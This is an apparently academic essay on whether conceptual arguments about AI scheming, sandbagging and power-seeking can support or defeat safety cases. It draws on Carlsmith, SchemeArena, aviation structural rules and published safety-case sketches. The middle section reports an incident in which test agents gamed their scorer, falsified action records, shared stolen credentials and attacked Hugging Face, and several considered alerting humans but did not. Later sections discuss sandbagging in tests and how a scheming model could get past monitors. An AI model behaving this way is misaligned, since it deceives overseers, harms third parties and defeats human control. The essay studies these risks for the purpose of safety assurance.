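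Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He distinguishes a strict counting argument, which treats every goal as equally likely, from a "hazy" one. He relies only on the hazy version, in which there are so many ways to be a schemer that scheming deserves substantial weight until someone understands what training selects for. Another reply is that people know networks can generalise well because engineers found methods that work and tested them on new data. Nobody has a comparable record for motives, because developers have no equivalent set of new examples where they can look up whether a model was scheming.

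The hazy argument still seems weak. It is a reason not to assign scheming a probability close to zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1% and 20%, the two probabilities of sandbagging that led to such different verdicts on M.

Carlsmith's other reason concerns training incentives and depends less on counting. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, learn how its training works, and realise that good performance serves that goal. Training would then reinforce whatever made it perform well. Alternatively, training might create the long-term goal, since it changes a model in small steps that increase its reward. If a model already has a half-formed goal, making that goal long-term might be an easier way to get it to work hard for reward than teaching it exactly what the developer wants.

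Several steps in this story face objections, some of which Carlsmith raises himself. Scheming may not be a good way to gain power, in which case a long-term goal would give the model no reason to scheme. Schemers also have to spend effort working out that they should behave well, which may put them at a disadvantage against models that behave well without thinking about it. Developers may be able to increase that disadvantage deliberately.

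In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational about means when it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires, and that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it can't fail in this way. If they are right, means-end rationality gives a model no general reason to resist retraining, which removes one motive for scheming.

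Gallow, by contrast, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them. The timing problem also doesn't settle how a model will behave. A model that wants to protect whales next year can foresee today that retraining would leave the whales without its help. It might resist retraining for that reason, whether or not it would be irrational to give in. Southan and colleagues have removed one argument that goal preservation is inevitable, but a model could still learn to preserve its goals.

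### Possible, likely or hidden

The arguments for scheming support three different conclusions:

| Conclusion | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Scheming is possible | A model could meet Carlsmith's three conditions |
| Scheming is likely | Training tends to produce models that meet them |
| A test would fail to reveal scheming | A scheming model could recognise the test, or behave well whenever it might be in one, without making a revealing mistake |

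The objections to counting arguments affect only the second conclusion. Even if Belrose and Pope are completely right, scheming is still possible. A test could also be unable to reveal scheming, however rare scheming is.

The same distinctions apply to power-seeking. Goal Realization is enough to make it worth considering, and Goal Pursuit is needed to make it likely. The difference is that neither implies a test would miss it, since a good test would probably catch a system that sought power openly. Concluding that a test would fail requires a further premise about concealment, which has to come from the argument for scheming or something like it.

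A model also needs the ability to hide its aims, so one with every reason to hide them might still give itself away. Google DeepMind has tried to build part of a safety case on tests of whether its models have the skills needed for concealment.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tries to measure several of these things separately. It places agents in simulated workplaces with tools, data and files. Some runs test whether an agent schemes of its own accord, which is relevant to how likely scheming is. Others give the agent guidance on how to scheme and test whether it succeeds, which is relevant to whether it could. The paper also examines whether agents that reason about scheming go on to do it, and whether agents sometimes scheme without such reasoning. If they often do, a developer cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch scheming.

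The design is more useful than a single "scheming rate", which could be low because the model is unwilling to scheme or because it is bad at it. But the five models tested were all at least a year old at the time: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o4-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o simulated the tool responses, so a more perceptive agent might notice that the environment was fake. A test like this cannot show what a model would do if it were sure it wasn't being tested.

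### The Hugging Face incident

For a long time, critics of these arguments could reply that no one had seen an AI system seek power or scheme. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. An incident in July 2026 gave both sides a case to examine.

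OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them then took part in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

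*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. This belief was apparently false, since OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

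The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
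| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them. These figures are rough because the investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do the sorting and did not have time to check it carefully. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them, although they did not notice it lying. The rest of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question.

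If the figures are roughly right, they are evidence for Goal Pursuit. The agents had the ordinary goal of passing a test, and they sought other people's access and credentials because these might help. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot". A reader of her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This hardly competes with Goal Pursuit, because Omohundro and Bostrom worried that a system trying very hard to achieve a harmless goal may find harmful means useful.

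The incident also weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped for that reason. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The models could evidently recognise the right answer, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about tumours, and still not act on it.

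It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents had a goal of controlling people, and a few of them kept to some limits. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher under a pretext of sorts, one objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The investigation did not cover whether agents like these would do something worse under other circumstances.

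The agents do not fit Carlsmith's description of schemers very well either. They had some situational awareness, since they recognized that they were in a test and reasoned at length about how it worked. But they mostly aimed for an immediate passing score, so they look more like systems that seek reward for its own sake than like schemers waiting for a later opportunity.

Several agents ended their own runs, or risked failing, to gather information that could only benefit others. This looks like caring about what happens after their own episode, which is one of the conditions for scheming. However, an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain situations, and this could explain the behaviour without any long-term plan.

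The evidence about concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, their target was the automated scorer, and they very rarely discussed deceiving humans. Some of the worst examples were misleading descriptions attached to malicious files. This kind of search finds clumsy deception more easily than skilful deception, and the investigators admit that they may have missed subtler cases.

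The incident makes one of the original three doubts look more serious for the developer of M. It shows that a model can interfere with the evidence, so reading the transcripts may no longer be enough to rule out a false record. The incident provides little direct evidence about sandbagging, because the agents were trying to make failures look like successes, whereas a sandbagging model hides its ability to succeed.

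The investigation could not settle whether training had encouraged this behaviour, which is the most important question for the argument from training incentives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If it found that training had rewarded agents for cheating, developers would have a specific fault to correct, but if it found no such fault, it would be harder to dismiss the agents' behaviour as the product of one careless training run.

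## Whether conceptual arguments should raise doubts or support claims

The developer of model M and a reviewer could agree on how strong the argument for scheming is but disagree about what to do with it. The reviewer might want to keep the safety case open because of it. The developer might ask why an untested argument should delay a case with 50 test results, and then reply with another untested argument, such as that M has no lasting goals and so nothing to scheme for. Whether either of them is being reasonable depends partly on whether their argument is used to raise a doubt about the case or to support a claim in it.

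### Four roles for a conceptual argument

A conceptual argument can do at least four jobs in a safety case:

- Name a hazard: M might copy itself to an outside server to avoid retraining, so the developer should consider what would happen if it did.
- Rebut a safety claim: the developer claims that M will not seek access it has not been given, but access helps with most tasks and training rewarded M for finishing tasks, so it probably will.
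- Undercut the evidence: M behaved well in every test, but a scheming model could have faked the same results.
- Supply a premise: severe harm through scheming requires situational awareness, and M has too little of it, so M cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

How much support a conceptual argument needs depends on whether it is used to list a hazard, rebut a claim or undercut the evidence for a claim. A hazard is worth listing if it is merely possible. To rebut a claim, an argument has to show that the bad behaviour is likely enough to make the claim false. An argument can undercut the evidence from tests without showing that the model is probably scheming, provided there is a real chance that it is and the tests would have given the same results either way.

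The premise about situational awareness needs the most support, because "requires" allows no exceptions. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming relies on a similar premise, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a possible exception. A model may not need to work out its situation if the relevant information is already in its context window (the text it is processing). For example, an employee might paste in a description of the company's monitoring system while asking for help with it.

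The premise also comes from the same kind of reasoning as the doubts, since nobody has studied a large sample of scheming models to find out which abilities they needed. A developer who relies on reasoning about which abilities a schemer would need can hardly reject reasoning about how a schemer would behave for being only theoretical.

### The asymmetry thesis

One response is to let conceptual arguments raise doubts but not settle them. Call this the asymmetry thesis. It has five premises:

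1. The developer has the burden of proof, so a safety claim stands only if there is no open, credible doubt about it.
2. A doubt is credible if someone can describe a mechanism that would make it correct and that fits what people know about the system.
3. Someone can describe such a mechanism by reasoning alone.
4. To close the doubt, the developer has to show that the mechanism is not at work in this system.
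5. Only evidence about this system can show that.

If all five are true, an untested argument is enough to raise a defeater but not to resolve one. A reviewer could keep M's safety case open by explaining how and why M might sandbag, and the developer could not close it just by explaining why M would have no motive to sandbag.

Nobody seems to have published the asymmetry thesis in this form, but some researchers come close to parts of it. Bloomfield and colleagues hold that an unrefuted doubt leaves a claim unsupported, even if nothing supports the doubt yet. On the other side of the asymmetry, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that a safety case cannot currently rest mainly on arguments that a model is aligned, because there is little agreement about how to make such arguments strong, or whether anyone can. They would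 still accept these arguments as additional support for a case that rests mainly on inability or control. Their position is milder than the asymmetry thesis, and it could change as the field improves.

Other researchers give reasoning a larger role. Goodenough and colleagues let an analyst remove a doubt by argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues count mathematical proofs and theoretical work, such as threat-modelling reports, as evidence alongside test results.

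Bloomfield and colleagues don't fully accept that conceptual arguments should only raise doubts either. They say people accept the evidence steps in a case because of observations and measurements, and the other steps by thinking about the system and understanding it. Every complete case has both kinds of step, so reasoning always provides some of the support. Their software also treats each step as sound until someone attaches a doubt to it, so an untested premise can support the top claim if nobody questions it.

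The thesis is still attractive because one of the two possible mistakes is more serious than the other. If a reviewer raises a doubt that turns out to be wrong, the developer loses time and money. If the developer closes a doubt that turns out to be right, people may get hurt. The developer also has an incentive to close such doubts.

### Four objections

Under the thesis, a doubt that no evidence could remove would block every safety case forever. The doubt about scheming can take this form. If a critic says that M is clever enough to pass any test anyone could devise, good results fit the critic's view as well as bad ones would. The problem also arises with more ordinary doubts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, list 18 defeaters in a trial safety case for an invented robotics company. One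 is that working with an AI agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. They rate it as severe and judge that more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it.

A defender of the thesis can reply that some doubts are impossible to remove because they have no content. "Something may be wrong that nobody could ever detect" applies equally to any system, so a reviewer can ignore it. The sandbagging doubt has content, since it implies that M has an ability that the right training might bring out. If the available methods are too weak to find that ability, the case is unfinished, but the developer can still improve the methods, restrict what M can reach, or make a smaller claim. However, the defender does have to concede that the developer can't close every legitimate doubt. Someone will have to accept the remaining doubts openly or decide not to release the system.

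Refuting a defeater also often requires theory, which is a problem for premise 5. Suppose the developer trains M further in the dangerous task, X, and M still fails. This counts against sandbagging only if that kind of training would have brought out a hidden ability. The developer might have tested this assumption only on other models, perhaps ones that researchers had deliberately trained to hold back. Evidence about M is therefore not enough. The defender can reply that the assumption has at least passed a test somewhere, but then the disagreement is about whether results from those models carry over to M.

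A related objection is that nobody can interpret evidence without some theory. Concluding from M's 50 failures that it cannot do X requires assuming that a capable M would have succeeded at least once. If untested reasoning could never support a claim, many test results could not either, and the thesis would rule out nearly every safety case for AI.

This objection seems correct, but it does not make all untested premises equally good. Compare these two:

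- A model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot choose to misbehave only in real use.
- A model with no lasting goals has no reason to hide what it can do.

The first premise is close to true by definition, so an experiment would add little. The second could easily be false. M might hide an ability because its training rewarded modest answers, or because it was following an instruction in the files it was given. The need for an experiment depends on whether the premise could be wrong in ways that only observation would reveal, and whether anyone has already checked for them.

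Scheming is a hazard and belongs in the hazard analysis, where engineers already have methods for rating and controlling hazards. But a control that reduces the hazard may not resolve the doubt scheming raises about the test results. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that when a defeater exposes a flaw in a system, the developer can add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition and masks it. Such a monitor would make a scheming M less dangerous, but it would not show whether M was trying during the 50 attempts, so the developer still couldn't cite them as proof that M is incapable. The developer therefore needs to record both the hazard and the doubt, and link the two entries, unless the revised case no longer uses the test results.

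### Where the asymmetry comes from

The thesis is wrong as a rule about reasoning, but a weaker version follows from how small a risk has to be before a developer can ignore it.

Suppose the developer argues that M has no motive to sandbag. A reviewer finds the argument convincing but thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake. If it does, the reviewer would go back to thinking that sandbagging was 20% likely. The chance of sandbagging is then at least 2% (0.1 × 0.2), even if the argument's conclusion is that sandbagging is impossible.

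A critic's argument may be just as likely to contain a mistake, but a mistake would matter less. If the argument would make sandbagging 20% likely when sound, a 10% chance that it is worthless lowers that only to about 18%. The critic only has to show that the risk is too large to ignore, and 18% is about as good as 20% for that.

The developer's difficulty therefore depends on the stakes. If M summarises meeting notes on an isolated computer, a 2% chance that it is hiding an ability to hack may be acceptable, and the untested argument could be enough. If that chance must be below one in 100,000, the reviewer would need to put the chance of a mistake in the argument below one in 20,000. That much trust seems hard to justify for a theory about AI motives that nobody has tested empirically.

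### When aircraft engineers may rely on analysis

Aircraft engineers have long had to decide how far to trust theory. The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.307 requires the manufacturer of a transport aeroplane to show that its structure is strong enough for every critical loading condition. The structure normally has to bear one and a half times the largest load expected in service without failing. The rule allows structural analysis only for structures "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer has to run tests.

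This is not a rule against theory. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, calls compliance by testing alone impractical in most cases and expects a large part of the supporting data to come from analysis. How much testing the analysis needs depends partly on how closely the structure resembles one that engineers have already tested:

| Type of structure | Typical support for the claim that it is strong enough |
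|---|---|
| New: the design or materials differ significantly from those of tested structures | Analysis with new strength tests |
| Similar new: comparable to a tested design | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited further testing |
| Derivative: nearly identical to structures on which engineers validated the analysis | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

For example, a new version of an aeroplane might be heavier and have some thicker parts to carry the extra load. If the materials and general layout stay the same, the manufacturer may not need another test. But changing the spacing of the ribs could require one, because the old tests may no longer validate the computer model of the structure. The FAA also considers what would happen if the structure failed.

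Under the guidance, a manufacturer should find out why test results do not match the analysis, even if the structure survived. By analogy, a model's good behaviour should not fully reassure a developer if it contradicts the developer's account of why the model behaves well. A developer might predict that M will refuse a harmful request because it is honest about its limits, then find that M agrees and quietly does nothing, which harms nobody but shows that the developer's theory of M was wrong.

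The rule resembles the weaker version of the asymmetry thesis. It allows a manufacturer to use analysis to show that a structure is strong enough only once the theory behind the analysis has a good enough record on similar structures, but it puts no such limit on an engineer who calculates that the structure might break.

M's developer would have trouble using this. The FAA lists what to compare, including loads, stresses, materials and how far the analysis goes beyond the earlier tests, but there is no agreed list for scheming. Two models might have the same design and differ only in a few weeks of training, and those weeks might have given one of them a reason to deceive. Until researchers know which similarities matter, it seems safest to treat most new frontier models as new structures. Even then, the comparison is generous to AI, because a model, unlike a wing, might behave better while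 it is being tested.

Safety cases could more easily borrow one part of the FAA's approach, which is that engineers can take conservative assumptions into account when deciding whether an analysis needs a test. A control argument could likewise assume that M is scheming. It would then not need a theory of M's motives, and if M were not scheming, the argument would be too cautious rather than too optimistic. It would still need good evidence about the safeguards and about what M could do to them.

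### Whether the argument would exist anyway

One can apply Bloomfield and Rushby's likelihood ratio to a conceptual argument by asking whether the argument could be made just as easily if its conclusion were false.

Suppose someone uses Carlsmith's counting argument to conclude that M is scheming. The argument requires no knowledge of M and could be made equally well if M were completely honest, so it does not help distinguish a scheming M from an honest one. At most, it can inform a reviewer's expectations about such models in general.

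The test also helps assess the general conclusion that training often produces schemers. Even if training rarely did, there is probably a good chance that intelligent people would still have come up with a plausible argument that it often does. In Belrose and Pope's example about neural networks, a counting argument also led to a false conclusion. Suppose a reviewer thinks that someone would find an argument this plausible in 90% of cases where the conclusion was true and 60% of cases where it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the argument would raise a 10% probability that the conclusion is true to only about 14%.

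An argument with premises about M itself could raise the probability of scheming much more. Suppose M's training rewarded it for results that took weeks to arrive, and its logs show it leaving instructions for later copies of itself. If half of all scheming models had a history like this but only 5% of honest ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the same 10% probability would rise to about 53%. Most of the extra support comes from observations of M, while the conceptual part of the argument explains why those observations matter.

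Reassuring arguments should face the same test. A developer can say of almost any model that it has no reason to deceive anyone because it was trained to be honest, but the developer could say this just as easily if the training had failed.

The test has two limits. First, a valid proof from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so a reviewer who can check every step should do that instead of estimating how easily people produce proofs. Second, an argument that does not raise the probability of scheming can still weaken the evidence from a test of M. The reviewer may initially have thought there was a 10% chance that M was scheming. An explanation of how M could recognise the test does not change that estimate, but it makes a good result weaker evidence against scheming. This is why the objection that "you could say that about any model" works against a claim to know that M is scheming,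 but not against a claim that the test could not detect scheming.

### Conditions for a conceptual defeater

These points suggest some conditions for admitting a conceptual defeater to a safety case. They draw on the criteria for documenting defeaters that Gohar and colleagues collected:

- It identifies the claim, evidence or inference it attacks.
- It sets out its premises separately.
- It has a scope, such as M with internet access and a memory that lasts between tasks.
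- It describes what would make the doubt weaker, or admits that nothing currently available would.

A doubt stated as separate premises gives the developer something to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a cascade in which one person makes a claim, another denies it and the first denies the denial, leaving them where they started. "M may be sandbagging" invites such a cascade, whereas "M can recognise this test, and its training gave it a reason to fail" gives the developer two premises to investigate. The scope of the doubt matters because, as Gohar and colleagues report, Rushby considers a challenge without a scope impossible to falsify.

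A critic should be able to add a doubt to the list without first showing that it is probably correct, since requiring that would mean settling the question before anyone had investigated it. But the proposed mechanism should fit what people know about the system. If M cannot remember anything between tasks and has no way to leave itself notes, a story in which it carries out a months-long plan needs at least one more premise.

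When ranking doubts, reviewers should consider how bad the consequences would be and how much of the case depends on the part each doubt challenges. Sandbagging should rank above the faulty scorer even if the two are equally likely, because it affects every test in which M could gain by failing, while the faulty scorer affects only one set of results. A range shows uncertainty about a doubt's probability better than a single figure. A doubt should rank near the top if it would change the decision at 20% but not at 1%, and nobody can rule out either figure.

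The developer could then deal with the doubt in one of these ways:

- Find evidence about M that would probably have looked different if the doubt were correct.
- Use a theory that has been reliable on similar models, and defend the similarity.
- Change M, its safeguards or the claim so that the doubt no longer matters.
- Accept the doubt as residual, with the reasons on record and a date or event that would reopen it.

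An untested argument could help with the last of these but should not be enough to mark a serious doubt as refuted. If the developer accepts the sandbagging doubt because M seems to have no motive, the record should give that as the reason. A new version of M, or an incident involving a similar model, would then be a reason to reconsider the decision. Gohar and colleagues also want the record to keep rejected arguments, so that later reviewers can see which doubts people considered and why they dismissed them.

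These conditions prevent a critic from blocking a case indefinitely with a doubt that has no stated mechanism, or a developer from dismissing a well-specified doubt just because they find it implausible. Applying the conditions still requires judgement, especially about which models are similar.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" as an assurance argument

So far the developer has claimed that a system is safe and a critic has used conceptual arguments to question that. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current techniques. They propose an international treaty to prohibit it.

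Barrett and colleagues used the book to test a method for making explicit what decision-makers understand. They did not try to decide whether the book is right. They sketched its argument in the form of an assurance case, in which the top claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes a catastrophe for civilisation. All four of these subclaims have to be true for the argument to work:

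| Subclaim | Content |
|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence, because capability grows with computing power and data and no barrier stands in the way |
| Unaligned | Developers cannot specify or inspect the goals that training produces, AI systems seek power as a means to their goals, and mere indifference to people is enough to kill them |
| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes containment |
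| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the system conceals its misalignment until people have lost control |

The study gives eight examples of relevant evidence, including benchmark results that improve from one generation of models to the next and experiments in which agents trained in one environment pursued the wrong goal in another. Barrett and colleagues note that the experiments used narrow systems and that researchers dispute whether the results extend to language models. Other examples are theoretical, such as Omohundro's and Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence. None of the eight directly addresses the "irreversible" subclaim, but the list is only a sample.

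Barrett and colleagues also examine several "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. These are simplifications that are not literally true but are close enough to the truth to aid understanding, like the frictionless surfaces in physics problems. They accept that capability has grown with computing power and data, but raise a possible defeater for the assumption that this will continue up to superintelligence. They also accept that people should model current AI systems as having goals nobody can fully list or inspect, but call for more theoretical work before anyone relies on this for future systems.

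They are too generous to two others. The first is that people should model AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, as having the goal of seeking power, because rewarding success leads systems to learn power-seeking as a means. But this is an inference from power being useful to systems pursuing it, which Thorstad disputes. The second is that a powerful misaligned AI would hide its misalignment until it was confident of winning. The empirical support they mention is that current systems have situational awareness. Concealment of this sort requires it, but a system could know that it was in a test and still behave openly.

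### Tethering a theoretical argument

Barrett and colleagues use the word "tethering" for connecting an argument to evidence and fact. An engineer can tether a claim about a bridge by measuring the bridge. Nobody can measure a superintelligence, because none exists. They argue that tethering is still possible, but that the evidence attaches to something else as uncertainty grows:

| Subject of the argument | What tethers it | What reviewers can check |
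|---|---|---|
| A system that people can test directly | Tests, measurements and experience of that system | The answer |
| An existing system that nobody can test exhaustively | Tests within limits, experience of similar systems, and mature theories for going beyond the tests | Part of the answer |
| A new system of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory and established engineering practice | Whether the argument is reasonable in light of precedent |
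| A system unlike any before it | Analogies, comparable transitions in history, and structural and theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led people to agree |

They put the book's argument in the last row, where the evidence supports a theory and the theory supports the claim about the system. For instance, the agent that learned to open chests with keys went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. Its behavior supports the theory that a goal learned in training may be the wrong one elsewhere. But it isn't direct evidence about superintelligence, so someone has to argue separately that the theory applies to superintelligence. Critics can attack either link, and an argument with more links is easier to contest.

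This description of what a conceptual argument needs is helpful because it shifts the question from whether there is any evidence to what the evidence supports. It also shows why M is hard to classify. M exists, so claims about its abilities fit the second row. A claim about its motives looks more like the last row, since there is no mature theory for inferring a model's motives from its behaviour in tests. A safety case can therefore contain both well-tethered and very poorly tethered claims about the same system.

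Barrett and colleagues recommend that decisions under this much uncertainty should increase understanding, for example through gradual deployment. That is sensible if problems appear while they are still small, but the "irreversible" subclaim is that there will be no usable warning. Anyone who recommends gradual deployment as an answer to the book first has to give a reason for rejecting that subclaim. Similarly, their observation that a government could sign the treaty later if it declined at first would be true only if the catastrophe had not already happened.

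### How the burden of proof changes sides

Barrett and colleagues point out that the claim of catastrophe could be the top claim of its own case or a counter-case against someone else's claim that advanced AI will be safe enough. This difference greatly affects the burden of proof.

If a company wrote a safety case for building a superintelligence, the book's argument would be a defeater, and the company would have to answer it. Reviewers could withhold approval without believing all four of the argument's subclaims. The company would also need to do more than disprove one of them. If it showed that a misaligned system would give some warning, for example, the book's argument would fail as stated, but people might still ignore the warning or be unable to act on it.

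If the top claim is that building it would cause a catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares have the burden of proof, and one unresolved defeater against any of the four subclaims leaves the top claim unsupported. Barrett and colleagues suspect that dismissing every significant defeater would be so hard that nobody could finish the case. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, "building it would cause a catastrophe" and "building it would be safe" could both be unsupported, so an unfinished case for catastrophe is not evidence of safety.

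A government deciding whether to sign the treaty could not wait for one side to complete its argument, and it might not need to, since a ban could be justified if extinction were fairly likely but not certain. The weak points in the four subclaims weaken this more modest claim much less. But the government would also need to know that a treaty was the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that it had to act now, and Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for both points far less fully. The government would have to weigh the case for a treaty against the medical, scientific and economic benefits it might give up, and against the risk that other countries would continue the banned work.

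## How published AI safety-case sketches use conceptual arguments

Researchers began publishing outlines of safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. Most are sketches of how a developer might argue that an imagined system is safe. They are worth comparing on four points:

- where the argument that a model may scheme or seek power comes in
- whether the writers record doubts as defeaters
- what would close each doubt
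- which conceptual premises support the safety claim

The sketches also differ in how they treat the model's motives. Some assume that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developer didn't intend, and argue that it would be safe anyway. Others try to show that misalignment is unlikely. Conceptual arguments about scheming matter much more to the second kind of case.

### The first framework

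*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. Three correspond to inability, control and alignment, though the paper calls alignment "trustworthiness". The fourth is for systems much more powerful than today's, whose developers might defer to AI advisers they have good reason to trust.

A model's motives make no difference if it cannot cause a catastrophe or if safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, however, the developer must address the possibility that the model behaves well only because someone is watching. Relying on AI advisers does not avoid this problem, since a scheming adviser could give false reassurance about other systems.

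Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers examine a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That is a fair historical point, but it does not show that using both would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby's counter-cases are a similar idea, and a risk case would at least require someone to set out the full argument for scheming.

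The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers based more detailed sketches on the framework's categories. The International AI Safety Report also drew on the paper to define safety cases.

### Three factors in the risk from scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, November 2024) lists seven ways that scheming could lead to unacceptable outcomes. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data or produce subtly flawed safety research. It might also hold back in tests, as in the sandbagging doubt about M, so that evaluators rate its hacking ability "medium risk" when it is "very high risk".

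Their definition of scheming is broader than Carlsmith's, which concerns how a model behaves during training. It also covers models that start scheming after release because of something in the material they are working with. A convincing argument that training rarely produces schemers would therefore not be enough for their purposes, because it would not cover a model that acquired its goal after release.

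They divide the risk into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Balesni and colleagues do not require developers to put numbers on these factors, and they expect any numbers to be badly calibrated. The formula is still useful for sorting arguments. A developer can try to lower the first factor by showing that the model lacks the awareness or reasoning that scheming needs. Alignment arguments concern the middle factor. The developer can lower the last factor by showing that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards, or that safeguards would stop it.

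Balesni and colleagues propose two kinds of alignment argument. In the first, the developer argues that tests would catch a scheming model before release. For instance, researchers might look inside the model for signs that it is trying to tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones. In the second, the developer identifies features of training that have led to scheming before and shows that they are absent. This second argument requires the conceptual premise that scheming has no other important causes, which is hard to defend when researchers have so few confirmed cases to study. Balesni and colleagues therefore give alignment arguments only a supporting role.

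"Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming" (2024) records doubts mainly as assumptions that the developer has to justify, and it says that nobody has yet confidently satisfied many of them. It described frontier models as close to being able to reason about scheming, but only in ways that people could easily oversee. The Hugging Face incident makes that less reassuring, because the agents reasoned at length about how to get past their scorer and nobody stopped them in time. Google DeepMind has since built part of a safety case on its models' lack of the abilities needed for scheming.

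### Misalignment as a worst-case assumption

Suppose M's developer thinks there is a 50% chance that M can scheme, a 2% chance that it will if it can, and a 1% chance that a scheming M would get past the safeguards and cause an unacceptable outcome. The risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A reviewer who distrusts the 2% can instead assume that M will scheme if it can, which raises the risk to 0.5 × 1 × 0.01, or one in 200.

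The developer's view of M's motives lowered the estimated risk by a factor of fifty. To get the estimate back to one in 10,000 without relying on that view, the developer would need safeguards that fail against a scheming M only once in 5,000 times.

Sketches based on control generally assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards, and then look for evidence that the safeguards would hold. This assumption is attractive because the reviewer and the developer no longer have to agree about Carlsmith's arguments. A developer who assumes that the model is scheming may still think this very unlikely, just as an engineer can design for a once-in-a-century storm without expecting one soon.

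The assumption has to cover the tests of M's abilities as well as the safeguards. If M held back in those tests, its chance of getting past the safeguards may be far higher than the estimated 1%.

Assuming the worst about M's motives removes the need to estimate how likely scheming is, but the developer still has to reason about what a scheming M would try. If the people attacking the safeguards on M's behalf never think of altering the monitoring logs, for example, their failure to get through is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an M that does think of it.

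### A cyber template with defeaters

Scheming has a smaller part in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a template for cyber inability that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published in November 2024. The hazard is a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways this could happen, designs a simpler task to stand in for each, and argues that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk because it fails at these tasks.

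One defeater in this template is that a model might scheme and get around the fine-tuning (further training) meant to bring out its abilities. Scheming here would undermine the evidence, while human attackers would cause the harm. Any inability case should include this defeater, even one that has nothing to do with AI takeover, because a model could hide a dangerous ability from its developer no matter who would eventually use it.

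The safety claim depends on two conceptual premises: that the list of attack routes includes the important ones, and that a model that fails a stand-in task would also be unable to do the corresponding real one. The second premise could be false if the real task were easier in some respect. For instance, a real company might leave a password in a public file, while the testers' simulated network contained no such mistake.

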